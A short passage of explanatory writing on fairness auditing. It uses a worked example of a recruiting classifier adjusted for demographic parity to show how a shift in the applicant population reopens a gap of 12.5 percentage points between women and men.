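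The tests need repeating whenever someone retrains the classifier, moves its cut-off, uses the encoder for another task or applies the system to different people. Suppose a recruiter takes the classifier adjusted for demographic parity to a new website, where 60% rather than 80% of the women's biographies mention patient education, while the men's stay the same. The unchanged classifier would accept 37.5% of the women and still 50% of the men, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.
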